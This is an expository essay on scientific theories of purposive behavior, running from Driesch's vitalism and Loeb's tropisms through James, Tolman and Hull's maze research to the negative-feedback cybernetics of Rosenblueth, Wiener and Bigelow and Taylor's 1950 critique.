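# Theories of Purposive Behavior: Negative Feedback, Directive Correlation, Goal-Directed Systems and Biological Function

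## What makes purposive behavior a problem for science?

Purposive behavior is behavior that seems to aim at some end, as when a bird builds a nest or a guided missile turns to follow its target. Teleology, from the Greek *telos* ("end" or "goal"), is the explanation of something by the end it serves. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato and Aristotle. In the 1940s, researchers in the new field of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, tried to define goal-directed behavior in ordinary causal terms. Biologists and philosophers of science soon joined them.

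Salmon hatch in a river, grow up at sea and come back as adults to spawn, most of them in the river where they hatched. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches a furnace on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warm enough. Most people would say that the salmon swims upriver in order to reach the stream where it hatched, and that the furnace comes on in order to bring the room back to 20 degrees.

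Saying that a salmon swims "in order to" get home means more than that it swims and then arrives. As the philosopher Matthew Tugby points out in *Teleology*, the phrase expresses a relation of means to end. It makes the arrival part of the explanation of the swimming, because it implies that the fish swims this way because doing so tends to get it home. The phrase also suggests that a fish in the wrong place would correct its course. *Genomic, morphological and migratory patterns in recovering Atlantic salmon populations*, a tracking study in the rivers of Yorkshire, contains a few examples. Most of the tagged fish went directly to their natal tributary, but one entered the Wharfe and then the Ure before it spawned in the Swale, which genetic evidence indicated was its natal river.

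When applied to the furnace, the phrase means that it burns because burning warms the room toward 20 degrees, and that it would burn longer if someone opened a window. People can use the phrase this way without thinking that the furnace wants anything. Tugby notes that scientists who give such explanations do not imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent.

### The worry about backward causation

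The arrival is supposed to explain the swimming, but it comes later. If a future outcome explains present behavior, it seems that the outcome must act backward in time. Few philosophers think this happens, and fewer would accept that it happens in every river and every heated room.

Tugby answers that the worry rests on a misunderstanding, because a teleological explanation does not require the outcome ever to occur. A knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything. Similarly, a salmon can be on its way home when a seal catches it at the river mouth. The salmon never arrived, so its arrival cannot have caused it to swim there, and whatever directed it was already in place while it swam.

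Biologists can explain in part how salmon return to their home stream. According to the literature summarized in *Behavioral evidence of olfactory imprinting during embryonic and larval stages*, young Pacific salmon imprint on the odors of their own stream and follow them when they mature. They also seem to remember a magnetic field. *Magnetic maps in animal navigation* reviews records of whether salmon bound for the Fraser River in western Canada passed Vancouver Island on the north or on the south. Fewer fish used a passage when its magnetic field differed more from the field at the river mouth at the time they had left it. The evidence is circumstantial but strong, and it points to a cause in the past. In a thermostat, the corresponding causes are the position of the dial and the present temperature. When a person walks to the station to catch a train, the cause is an intention that precedes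 the walk.

This removes the need for a cause that acts backward in time, but it leaves the harder question of what makes behavior purposive. Everything that happens has earlier causes, including the fall of a stone, and most of it is not aimed at anything. If the fish's actual arrival does not make its swimming homeward, then something about the fish, or about the fish and the river together, must do so.

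### Driesch and Loeb

Scientists were also wary of explaining things by goals because earlier explanations of that kind had been abandoned. *Nature's Purposes*, a volume on function and design in biology, names two discredited sources of teleological ideas. One was Aristotle's view that natural objects move to fulfill purposes within them, which Galileo discredited. The other was the view that God's will directly produces every natural event, which scientists gave up as untestable. Biologists dropped both views but still found it hard to describe an organ or an instinct without mentioning what it was for. Early in the twentieth century, some of them took this difficulty as evidence for vitalism, the doctrine that physics and chemistry cannot fully explain living things.

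The German biologist Hans Driesch, in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), used experiments on embryos to argue for vitalism. Wilhelm Roux had killed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg and seen the other grow into half an embryo, as one would expect if each part of the egg was already set to form a particular part of the animal. Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea-urchin egg and expected half-embryos too. The next morning he found a whole embryo, normal except in size, which became a small larva. One of the first four cells could also develop this way. He then squeezed eggs between glass plates, so that eight cells which normally lie in two rings of four formed a single flat sheet. The eggs still developed into normal animals, although every nucleus now had different neighbors.

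Driesch wrote the fate of any element X of such an embryo as a function f(s, l, E), where s is the size of the whole, l is the position of the element within it, and E is a constant that covers the proportions of the form to come. He argued that E could not be a machine, by which he meant any definite arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a definite effect. If it were, each fragment that can grow into a whole larva would have to contain the complete machine. But the experimenter can cut the fragment from anywhere, in any size above a certain minimum, and the possible fragments overlap. Every bit of the embryo would therefore have to serve as every different part of a great many complete machines, which Driesch thought absurd. He also rejected a purely chemical explanation, because a skeleton has many shapes but only one material. He concluded that E was not an arrangement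 of physical and chemical agents, and called it entelechy, borrowing Aristotle's word, for something "which bears the end in itself".

The proof works by elimination, as Driesch acknowledged, so it fails if he missed an alternative. He ruled out only machines whose parts have fixed places, and his own illustration suggests another kind. He compared the cells that build the larva's skeleton to workmen on a bridge, any of whom can do any job in any position, so that the bridge gets finished even if some of them fall ill. If every workman had the same instructions and acted on where he stood and who was next to him, the crew would need no invisible foreman, and it would have no fixed layout to cut in half.

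Jacques Loeb, a physiologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, rejected entelechy. In *The Organism as a Whole*, Loeb (1916) argued that the idea of design in the planets' motion stopped being useful once the law of gravitation explained that motion, and that biologists should expect the same wherever a life process turns out to obey a simple physical law. His reply to Driesch about the embryo was rather weak. He accused Driesch of treating the egg as if it had no structure, but Driesch had postulated a polar, two-sided structure in it. Loeb also called the egg "the embryo in the rough", which does not explain why half of it should develop into a whole embryo.

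Loeb's account of movement was better supported. His theory of tropisms, or forced movements, starts from the symmetry of the body. When light falls more strongly on one eye of a light-seeking insect, chemical reactions speed up on that side, and the muscles that turn the animal toward the light tighten. Once both eyes receive equal light, the muscles on both sides pull equally and the insect goes straight ahead. Loeb (1918) wrote in *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* that this looks like will, but "the animal is forced to go where carried by its legs". Certain insects with one eye blackened walk in circles, as the theory predicts.

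Loeb's favorite example was the caterpillar of the moth *Porthesia chrysorrhoea*. The larvae wake in spring low on a shrub and climb to the young leaves at the top, apparently in search of food. Loeb put unfed larvae into test tubes that pointed toward a window and placed their favorite leaves close behind them. The larvae crawled to the window end and starved there. Larvae that have eaten lose almost all their attraction to light, which is why they can climb down when the top leaves are gone.

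Loeb also pointed to a machine built by the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. It was a box on three wheels, about three feet long, with two lenses on the front and a light-sensitive selenium cell behind each. When only one cell received light, an electromagnet turned the steering wheel until the other cell was lit as well. The box followed a hand flashlight around a room at about three feet per second. Loeb saw no more reason to attribute sensations to a lower animal that moves toward a light than to the box. He wrote that the study of animal conduct becomes scientific only in so far as it "drops the question of purpose". He was inclined to extend this view to humans, and described a man's persistent courtship of one woman as a complicated tropism, with sex hormones and memory images as the orienting forces.

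The starving caterpillars show that food, the goal an observer would naturally name, had no part in steering the unfed larvae. The larvae still had a consistent direction, since they made for the light every time. Loeb took Hammond's box to prove that following a light requires no purpose, but it is equally good evidence that purposive behavior requires no entelechy. Elsewhere in the same book, he describes a dog with an injured left brain hemisphere that tends to veer left. When shown a piece of meat, the dog still reaches it in a fairly straight line, because each veer shifts the image of the meat on its retina, and the shift tightens the muscles that turn the dog back. Loeb wanted to show that this movement is automatic, and it may be. But the dog also holds its course against a constant disturbance, and that pattern needs describing whether or not anyone calls it purposive. Engineers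 later called this kind of correction negative feedback.

Even Driesch's vitalism left room for a process to be both goal-directed and mechanical. Another vitalist, Gustav Wolff, held that purposeful adaptation was enough to prove vitalism. Driesch argued that it proves only teleology, a broader notion, and that the vitalist must still rule out a machine as its underlying cause. The theories of the 1940s and after set out to explain what a goal-directed mechanical process would be.

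### Some terms

The thermostat is a simple example for defining the basic terms. The *system* is the set of things chosen for study, here the thermostat, the furnace and the room. A *variable* is any feature of the system that can take different values, such as the temperature of the room or whether the furnace is on. The *state* of the system is the set of values that its variables have at one moment, such as 18 degrees with the furnace burning. A *perturbation*, such as an open window on a cold day or a clogged burner, is a change from outside or inside the system that would move it away from its goal if nothing compensated. The *goal state* is the condition that the system tends to reach or keep.

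Suppose the room is at 20 degrees, someone opens the window, and the temperature falls. The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as it cools and eventually closes a circuit, which starts the furnace. As the room warms, the strip bends back and opens the circuit. For the salmon, the variables include the fish's position and the odors that reach it, and a wrong turn into another tributary is a perturbation. The goal state is the fish's being in its natal stream. This state is distinct from the stream itself, which is an object, and the distinction matters when the object is missing.

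Processes and behaviors have goals, whereas parts have functions. For example, the function of the metal strip in a thermostat is to gauge temperature. Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

### What a theory of goals has to do

Defining goal-directed behavior as behavior caused by an intention avoids backward causation, but it leaves out the tadpole that turns into a frog, and the thermostat. The theorist Gerd Sommerhoff wanted an account that applied equally to human agents, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems, and according to Okasha, the philosopher Ernest Nagel approved of this aim. The account also had to be causal. It could mention variables, states and how they depend on one another, but it could not use "goal" or "purpose" to define a goal. Tugby remarks that if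 such an account succeeded, scientists could keep using teleological language with a clear conscience, since they could in principle do without it.

Okasha states three tests that an account of purposive behavior must pass. One is that it must exclude trivial cases. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. The marble therefore fits the description "tends toward an end state despite perturbations," but nearly everyone in the debate wanted to say that it has no goal. The difficulty is to exclude the marble while still counting a thermostat as goal-directed, because the thermostat obeys the laws of physics just as strictly.

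The account must also allow for failure. A salmon may swim toward a natal stream that has dried up, and a thermostat may try to switch on a furnace that has run out of fuel. Salmon also miss under ordinary conditions. In the Yorkshire study, all but one of the tagged fish reached their river of origin, an accuracy of about 91 percent. *High Levels of Straying in Returning, Repeat‐Spawning Atlantic Salmon* (Flávio, Sortland et al., 2026) reports heavier straying between two neighboring Danish rivers. A definition that equates the goal with wherever the system ends up cannot count these strays as failures.

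Finally, the account must identify which goal the system is pursuing. A homing salmon approaches its natal stream, but it also approaches fresh water, a remembered odor and a place to spawn. If someone leaves a lamp burning beside a thermostat, the metal strip stays near 20 degrees while the room goes cold, and it is no longer obvious which of the two temperatures the device was regulating all along. Biologists who measure straying avoid this problem by fixing the home river in advance. *In and out* explains that hatcheries in the Columbia River basin put a magnetized wire about a millimeter long into the head of each marked young salmon to record where they released it, so biologists know which river counts as home when the adult is found. A theory of goals has no such record and must identify the goal from the system itself. Okasha thinks that behavior alone does not settle which goal that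 is, and that no definition of the kind Nagel and Sommerhoff wanted has yet passed all three tests at once.

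## Why did early psychologists treat persistence with varying means as the mark of purpose?

Half a century before cybernetics, psychologists had a rough test for telling purposive behavior from mere movement, which was to put an obstacle in the way and see what happened. The best-known version is in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), by the American psychologist William James. Iron filings fly toward a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never go around its edge. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising in a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar, although moving a short way down past the rim would free them. A frog that needs air under the same jar explores, swims back down and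 comes up outside it.

"With the lover it is the end which is fixed," James wrote, while the path can change indefinitely. By this criterion, behavior is purposive when it reaches a constant end by means that vary with the circumstances. The test requires an obstacle, because without one Romeo and the filings do the same thing. The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt also noticed this pattern. According to *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, he argued that an act such as greeting a friend can take endlessly many physical forms, so a description of the forces involved leaves out what makes it a greeting.

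James treated persistence with varying means as evidence of a mind because he thought purpose was a mental cause. In his view, an intelligent agent's idea of an end that has not yet come about helps determine what the agent does.

Experiments on frogs made the inference from varied means to mind look less secure. When a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is then amputated, the left foot often wipes off the acid instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that no mere machine would do this, since the right trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres would often escape from under a glass bell, much like James's intact frog. Either a frog's spinal cord has a mind, or nerves can produce this pattern without any idea of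 an end. James reported these arguments without ruling on them, and he noted that in some trials the stump only waves in the air.

### From a mental cause to a pattern in behavior

William McDougall, a British psychologist who moved to Harvard in 1920, still attributed purposive behavior to a mental cause but described its outward signs more exactly. His *Outline of Psychology* (1923) listed six. The animal moves with some spontaneity, and it keeps moving after the initial stimulus has gone. It changes direction, and it stops once it has brought about a particular kind of change in its situation. It also prepares for that change in advance, and it improves with repetition. The stopping is a useful addition to James's criterion because, when a caged animal tries one thing after another, an observer learns what it was after by seeing which result ends the activity.

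McDougall believed that all six marks were signs of striving, which people know from their own experience and which mechanical causes could not explain. He was impatient with colleagues who tried to do without the idea of striving. In a later edition of *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he remarked that American psychologists had found "set," "drive" and "incentive" indispensable for describing animals, despite what he called their anthropomorphic implications.

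Two of James's former students at Harvard located purpose in the body rather than the mind. The psychologist Edwin Holt, in *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), took the "wish" as the unit of mind and defined it as a course of action that some bodily mechanism is ready to carry out, whether or not it ever does. An observer can discover a wish from outside. Someone who sees a man walk past the window does not yet know whether he is going to the theater or to something beyond it, but can find out by looking for the object that his movements continue to depend on as conditions change.

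The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry added learning to this account. In *Docility and Purposiveness* (1918) he used "docility" in its old sense of teachability, to mean an animal's capacity to try various acts and keep the ones that work. An experiment by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, described in Clark Hull's *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), illustrates this capacity. Thorndike shut cats in a box and released some only when they licked themselves and others only when they scratched themselves. The cats eventually learned to do whichever act opened the box, and with practice the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head. Neither act has any natural connection with escape, so only its result distinguishes it from the cat's other acts. Perry held that purpose is a disposition of the organism that governs this selection and becomes visible as the animal learns.

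Edward Tolman studied under both Holt and Perry. As a behaviorist, he held that psychology should deal only with what an observer can record. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), he described the human being as a mechanism that responds to external stimuli in variable ways. His main book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), defined purpose as docility. A response has a purpose, relative to some end, if the animal is ready to try alternatives by trial and error when the response fails, and then to settle on whatever reaches that end more efficiently. Purpose is therefore a feature of the behavior itself, so an observer can identify it without access to the animal's feelings. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits Tolman as the first to see that psychologists had to open the concepts of purpose and knowledge to experiment.

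### What rats learn in a maze

Most of these experiments used rats in mazes. A rat that has learned a maze runs it quickly and almost without error, and many psychologists thought it had acquired a chain of movements. On this theory, each movement produces sensations in the muscles and joints (kinaesthesis) that set off the next movement, so the end of the maze plays no part in directing the run.

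The theory had evidence behind it, which Curtis (1936) reviews in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze*. In 1907 John B. Watson, the founder of behaviorism, found that rats could run a maze well after losing their sight, their sense of smell or most of their hearing. One rat without sight, smell or whiskers learned the maze with difficulty but eventually ran it perfectly. A year later Harvey Carr and Watson trained rats in a maze with long parallel alleys, then removed the middle section, which shortened every alley but kept the order of turns the same. The rats tended to run too far and hit the end walls, as one would expect if they were repeating a learned series of movements.

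Other results in the same review do not fit this explanation. Watson also put trained rats down at unfamiliar points in the maze, and more than half set off correctly without first turning a corner. They cannot have relied on kinaesthesis alone, because straight alleys feel the same except in length. Stella Vincent built a raised maze with hinged walls. When she let the walls down, the distances and turns stayed the same, but the rats had to relearn the maze as if it were new.

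D. A. Macfarlane, working at Berkeley, instead changed the movements and kept the route the same. *The Role of Kinaesthesis in Maze Learning* (1930) describes rats trained to swim through a flooded maze to food. Once they knew the way, Macfarlane put in a floor so that they could run through. After a brief disturbance, the rats took the correct route with few errors. If they had learned a fixed chain of movements, they should have had to start again, as Vincent's did. Swimming and running use different movements and produce different sensations, so the first link in the chain would no longer have supplied the stimulus for the second.

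The result shows that the rats had learned something more general than a series of muscular contractions, but not that they were aiming for the food throughout. They might have learned a chain of turns instead of limb movements, going left at one junction and right at another by whatever gait was available. The experiment is evidence for variable means, but testing whether the end is fixed requires blocking the route, which Macfarlane did not do.

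### Hull's habits and Tolman's reply

An obvious objection to this approach is that its vocabulary assumes a mind. An observer who calls the wall an obstacle and the climb a means has already decided that Romeo is after something. The objection has no force against James and McDougall, because they assumed a mind openly. It is harder for Tolman to answer, because he defined purpose by what an observer can record, but relative to "some end," and did not say how the observer identifies that end without thinking of the animal as wanting it.

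Hull thought he could avoid the difficulty by deriving purposive behavior from the laws of habit. According to Gondra (2009), he began his theory after hearing a 1925 lecture by Kurt Koffka, a leader of the Gestalt school, and wanted to answer that school's criticisms of Watson. Hull agreed with the critics that the simple chain theory had failed as a universal explanation. In 1930 he proposed adding a stimulus that lasts through the whole performance, such as hunger cramps. Because this stimulus is present at every step, the animal comes to associate it with every act in the series.

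In Hull's numerical example, hunger prompts the second act in a series with a strength of 2 units, the third with 3, the fourth with 4 and the last with 5. The sensation left by the first act adds 2 units to the second. The second act then has a total strength of 4, but the last has 5, so the animal goes straight from the first act to the last. Hull compared this to a person who works out 49 times 67 on paper and, when asked again soon afterward, simply answers 3,283.

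This explains shortcuts but not detours like the one Romeo needs. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, Hull (1934) introduced the habit family, a group of habits that begin with the same stimulus and end in the same reaction. For example, someone who meets a pool of water on a footpath can go around it on either side and return to the path. Hull supposed that rats build up a large family of such habits by running about freely when young. To test this, he suggested raising rats in the dark, suspended in a hammock with their feet on a small treadmill, and seeing whether they are worse at finding alternative routes.

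Hull (1937) gave the full derivation three years later in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, deducing thirteen theorems, in the manner of geometry, from six postulates about stimuli, association and the weakening of unrewarded responses. The theorem about obstacles starts with an animal that has learned two routes from the same place to the same food, one by a stronger habit than the other. At first the animal takes the route with the stronger habit. If something blocks that route, the habit goes unrewarded and weakens. Some of this weakening spreads to the other habit, but if that one is strong enough to survive, it eventually becomes the stronger of the two and the animal goes the other way. Hull called such behavior striving. It is directed by a small part of the eating response that can occur in advance, such as salivation, which he called the animal's intent. A goal is the rewarding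 state of affairs to which the behavior is directed.

None of the postulates mentions consciousness, and Hull said that anyone who thought it was needed should produce a rival system that used it. He also derived a case in which the animal gives up because repeated failure on the blocked route has weakened the open one too far. This effectively answers the charge of smuggling. But the theorem assumes that the animal already has a second habit that leads to the goal, so it explains how an animal switches between routes but not how it finds one it has never taken. Hull's definition also ties goals to rewards, so it is unclear how it applies to an animal whose first attempt at something is already directed.

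Tolman and C. H. Honzik had already done an experiment in 1930 that bears on the dispute. Their rats had learned three paths to food and preferred the short one, then the medium one, then the long one. The short and medium paths shared a final stretch. When the experimenters blocked the short path before the shared stretch, the rats turned back and took the medium path. When they blocked the shared stretch, closing both paths, most of the rats went straight to the long one. If the rats had simply followed their next strongest habit, they would have tried the medium path first. Later experimenters who repeated the test got mixed results, so it does not settle the dispute. Hull could also reply that failure on the shared stretch weakens the medium habit more than the long one, but he would then need a rule for how the weakening spreads.

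Tolman explained such detours by proposing that rats learn something like a map. In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), he compared his opponents' picture of the brain to a telephone exchange, which connects incoming calls to outgoing ones, and his own to a control room, where incoming signals go into a tentative map of the surroundings. Many readers have taken this for a return to mental causes. Carroll, in *Purpose and Cognition*, holds that Tolman showed how to study cognition within a behaviorist framework. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, gives a more behaviorist reading, arguing that the maps were metaphors for causal relationships and that Tolman continued to regard his inner variables as "merely an aid to thinking".

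If so, Tolman can answer the charge of smuggling by saying that he postulated nothing mental and used such variables only to connect what the experimenter arranges with what the animal does. This makes his theory less definite than Hull's. As Delmore recounts, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl granted in 1954 that Tolman's experiments were a problem for the habit theorists, but complained that the word "map" hid serious gaps in his own account. Edwin Guthrie had said in 1935 that Tolman left the rat "buried in thought," because nothing in the theory explained how it gets from knowing the way to moving its legs.

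### How much variation, and over which obstacles?

In *The Directiveness of Organic Activities* (1945), the British biologist E. S. Russell extended the criterion beyond animals that learn, applying it to growth, wound healing and the regeneration of lost parts as well as to behavior. Such activity usually stops when it reaches its goal and continues when it does not. If one method fails, the organism may use another, and the end state is more constant than the way of reaching it. Russell regarded directiveness as a pattern that biologists can observe in cells and embryos without supposing that they foresee anything, and he treated conscious purpose as a special case of it. He also doubted that physics and chemistry could explain directiveness, although the signs he listed do not require that conclusion.

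If the criterion covers a healing wound, it seems to cover a river too. The behaviorist Albert Weiss, whom Hull quotes, described a raindrop that falls from leaf to leaf, sinks into the soil or runs over it, and passes through rill, brook and river to the sea. The drop can take very different routes to the same end. Weiss offered this as a model of human purpose, which he thought was only more complicated. James's filings and trapped bubbles stay where the obstacle stops them, but water flows around a boulder, and if a bank holds it back, it rises until it spills over. Hull replied that a resemblance between water and an animal proves nothing until someone derives both from the same postulates by the same reasoning. That is a sound rule for comparing theories, but it gives an observer no way to tell the two kinds of behavior apart by watching.

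Requiring more variation does not help, because the headless frog has only one other foot to use and a thermostat has only the furnace to heat the room, while the raindrop has countless routes. There is also no neutral way to count means. Someone recording limb movements would say that Macfarlane's rats used two quite different means, but someone recording their path through the maze would say that they did the same thing twice.

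The choice of obstacle matters just as much. Carr and Watson's rats ran into walls when the alleys were shortened, yet Watson's rats could find their way from an unfamiliar starting point. Loeb's starving caterpillars did not even turn away from the light. No animal gets past every obstacle, so success or failure at a single one cannot show whether it had a goal. James, McDougall, Tolman and Russell gave no rule for deciding which obstacles a purposive system has to overcome. The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later tried to state one formally.

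## Is purpose the same thing as negative feedback?

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behavior teleological when the object's remaining distance from a goal controls what it does next. A frog escaping from under a jar meets this standard, as does a target-seeking torpedo. A raindrop running to the sea also gets past obstacles, but its behavior is not teleological because the sea does not affect its course on the way down.

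The idea came out of wartime gunnery. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) recounts that Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, offered his services to the head of American war research in September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on an anti-aircraft predictor. An aircraft flying at 100 meters per second covers two kilometers during a shell's 20-second flight, so a gunner has to aim ahead of it. The predictor was supposed to use tracking data to forecast where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as action that reduces the gap between a present state and an intended one. Arturo Rosenblueth, the third author, was a Mexican physiologist who had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon,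 known for studying how the body keeps its internal conditions steady.

Rosenblueth and his coauthors generalized from self-correcting machines, which had existed for centuries, and applied one analysis to machines, animals and people. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces such machines to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who kept the water in a clock at a constant level with a mechanism like the float in a toilet tank. In James Watt's governor of 1788, two spinning metal balls move apart when a steam engine speeds up, and their movement reduces the supply of steam.

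### Behavior seen from outside

They studied an object only through its dealings with its surroundings. Output is any change the object produces in the surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object. Behavior is any change in the object's relation to its surroundings that is detectable from outside. They contrasted this method with what they called functional analysis, which examines how an object works inside. Functional analysis finds deep differences between animals and machines because an animal is mostly protein and water and a machine is mostly metal, but their outward behavior can still take the same form.

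Behavior in this sense includes nearly everything that happens, so "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" subdivides it with a series of questions. Each question in the table applies only if the answer to the one above it was yes.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its own movement? | Active: a running cat | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can an observer interpret the behavior as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
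| Do signals from the goal change the behavior while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a machine that steers by the light of its target | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object respond to where the goal is going to be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following whatever attracts it |

Predictive behavior can be classified by order. A cat that runs to intercept a mouse must extrapolate one path, which is first-order prediction. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must also foresee the stone's path, which is second-order prediction, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. The anti-aircraft gunner's problem resembles the stone-thrower's, since both the aircraft and the shell are moving. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably cannot make third-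 or fourth-order predictions, and that this might account for part of the gap between humans and other mammals. They admitted that their whole classification of behavior was one of many possible ones, and that each division picks out a single interesting feature and lumps everything else together.

The second question, whether behavior is purposeful, depends on the definition of a goal. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as when the torpedo hits the ship. Behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to such a condition. The paper acknowledges that this wording is vague enough to make the distinction between purposeful and purposeless behavior look useless, but defends the distinction by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides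 to drink from a glass of water chooses the purpose but not which muscles to contract or in what order, and the movements follow automatically. The paper suggests that this is why a physiologist who stimulates the motor areas of the brain produces movements but not voluntary acts.

This defense relies on what goes on inside a person, which the method was meant to leave out, and it does not carry over to torpedoes. It also does not show which interpretations are allowed. An observer could say that the hands of a clock are on their way to twelve. Rosenblueth and his coauthors had already answered that there is no specific final condition toward which the clock's movement "strives," but their definition was supposed to explain striving.

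"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back," yet it includes a class of purposeful behavior without feedback. Its example is a snake, whose strike is so fast that nerve impulses from the eye could not reach the muscles in time to alter it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two ways. On this reading, purposeful behavior needs a signal from the goal at some time, if only to start it, while teleological behavior needs signals throughout. This works for the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not for the paper's other example, a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp although the machine cannot detect light. No signal from the lamp ever reaches that machine. Only the person who aimed it saw the lamp, and the paper denies that a gun is purposeful because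 its performance does not include the attainment of a goal.

The 1943 paper equated negative feedback with teleology, which it treated as one kind of purpose, rather than with purpose as a whole. An observer can test for teleology by moving the target after the action has begun. A homing torpedo turns to follow its target, whereas a striking snake misses if the frog jumps aside in mid-strike.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also claims that purposefulness has nothing to do with causes of any kind, which Nahas finds needlessly radical. He thinks the intended point was probably that questions about causes belong to functional analysis. The claim is unnecessary in any case, since negative feedback involves only ordinary causes, with the error at one moment changing the movement at the next.

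### How an error corrects itself

A numerical example shows how this works. Let the error *e* be the distance between a machine and its target, positive on one side of the target and negative on the other. At each step the machine detects the error and moves back by *k* times that amount. Engineers call *k* the gain. The error that remains is

*e*(next) = (1 − *k*) × *e*(now)

so every step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. Starting from an error of 8, three values of *k* give three kinds of behavior:

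| Gain | Multiplier | Error at successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| *k* = 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| *k* = 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |

With a gain of 0.5, the machine closes half the distance to its target each time. With a gain of 1.5, it overshoots, but by less each time, so it still gets closer. With a gain of 2.5, it overshoots by more each time and moves farther away. The dividing line is a gain of 2, at which the machine swings between 8 and −8 forever.

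Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers toward a moving light, guided by the light's direction and strength. If it turns too far, it receives an even stronger stimulus to turn the other way, and turns too far again. The swings grow until it misses the target. Their explanation was that feedback without enough damping becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation, which means that it adds to the error.

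In the table, every correction at a gain of 2.5 points toward the target but is too big. The reversal mentioned earlier can come from delay. Suppose the gain is 1.5, which was safe before, but each correction uses the reading from one step earlier. If the error starts at 8 and the reading before that was also 8, the errors are 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29. By the second correction, the machine has passed its target and stands at −4, but the correction is still based on the old reading of 8, so it pushes the machine another 12 units in the wrong direction.

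Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot and swing back and forth when they try to pick up a pencil. According to Nahas, Rosenblueth answered at once that there was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, often associated with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Patients with this condition show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

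The comparison gave physiologists something to test, which few theories of purpose had done, but it was weak evidence for the proposal. Growing swings can result from either too high a gain or a signal that arrives too late, so we cannot tell from the tremor which of these a healthy cerebellum prevents, or whether it does something else.

The runaway machine also shows how an account based on feedback can allow for a system that has a goal but misses it. The machine gets farther from its target with every step, yet its distance from the target drives each movement. An observer who assumed a constant gain could even work out the target from the outside, as the one point from which the successive distances keep the same ratio. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition that the object "reaches," so the paper can allow for failure only by relying on the feedback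 mechanism instead of that definition.

### The exchange of 1950

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published the philosopher Richard Taylor's attack on the paper, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper.

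Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued in part that the definitions in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* admit almost anything. He pointed out that a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move, since its relation to its surroundings changes. He also noted that the paper uses the word "correlation" only once and never defines it, and that in ordinary usage the word covers any mutual relationship between two things. A stray firework that comes down in a chimney is active, because it carries its own fuel, and it reaches a final condition in which it has a definite relation in space to another object. Only the phrase "may be interpreted" keeps it from counting as purposeful, and how that phrase applies depends on the observer.

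Taylor's deeper complaint was that the definition loses the ordinary meaning of purpose. Even apart from the problems of missing goals and of behavior that fits several goals at once, he doubted that anyone could identify a lifeless object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener answered with the example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behavior whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it. In another passage, which Nahas quotes, they insisted that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from the structure of the thing that acts.

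The example does show that the man on the road can predict the car's path in the same way whoever or whatever is steering. He should expect it to turn when he turns. But in the example, the reader is told at the start that the purpose is to run him down. An observer sees only a car following a man, and a driver who wanted to return the man's wallet might take the same route for most of the way.

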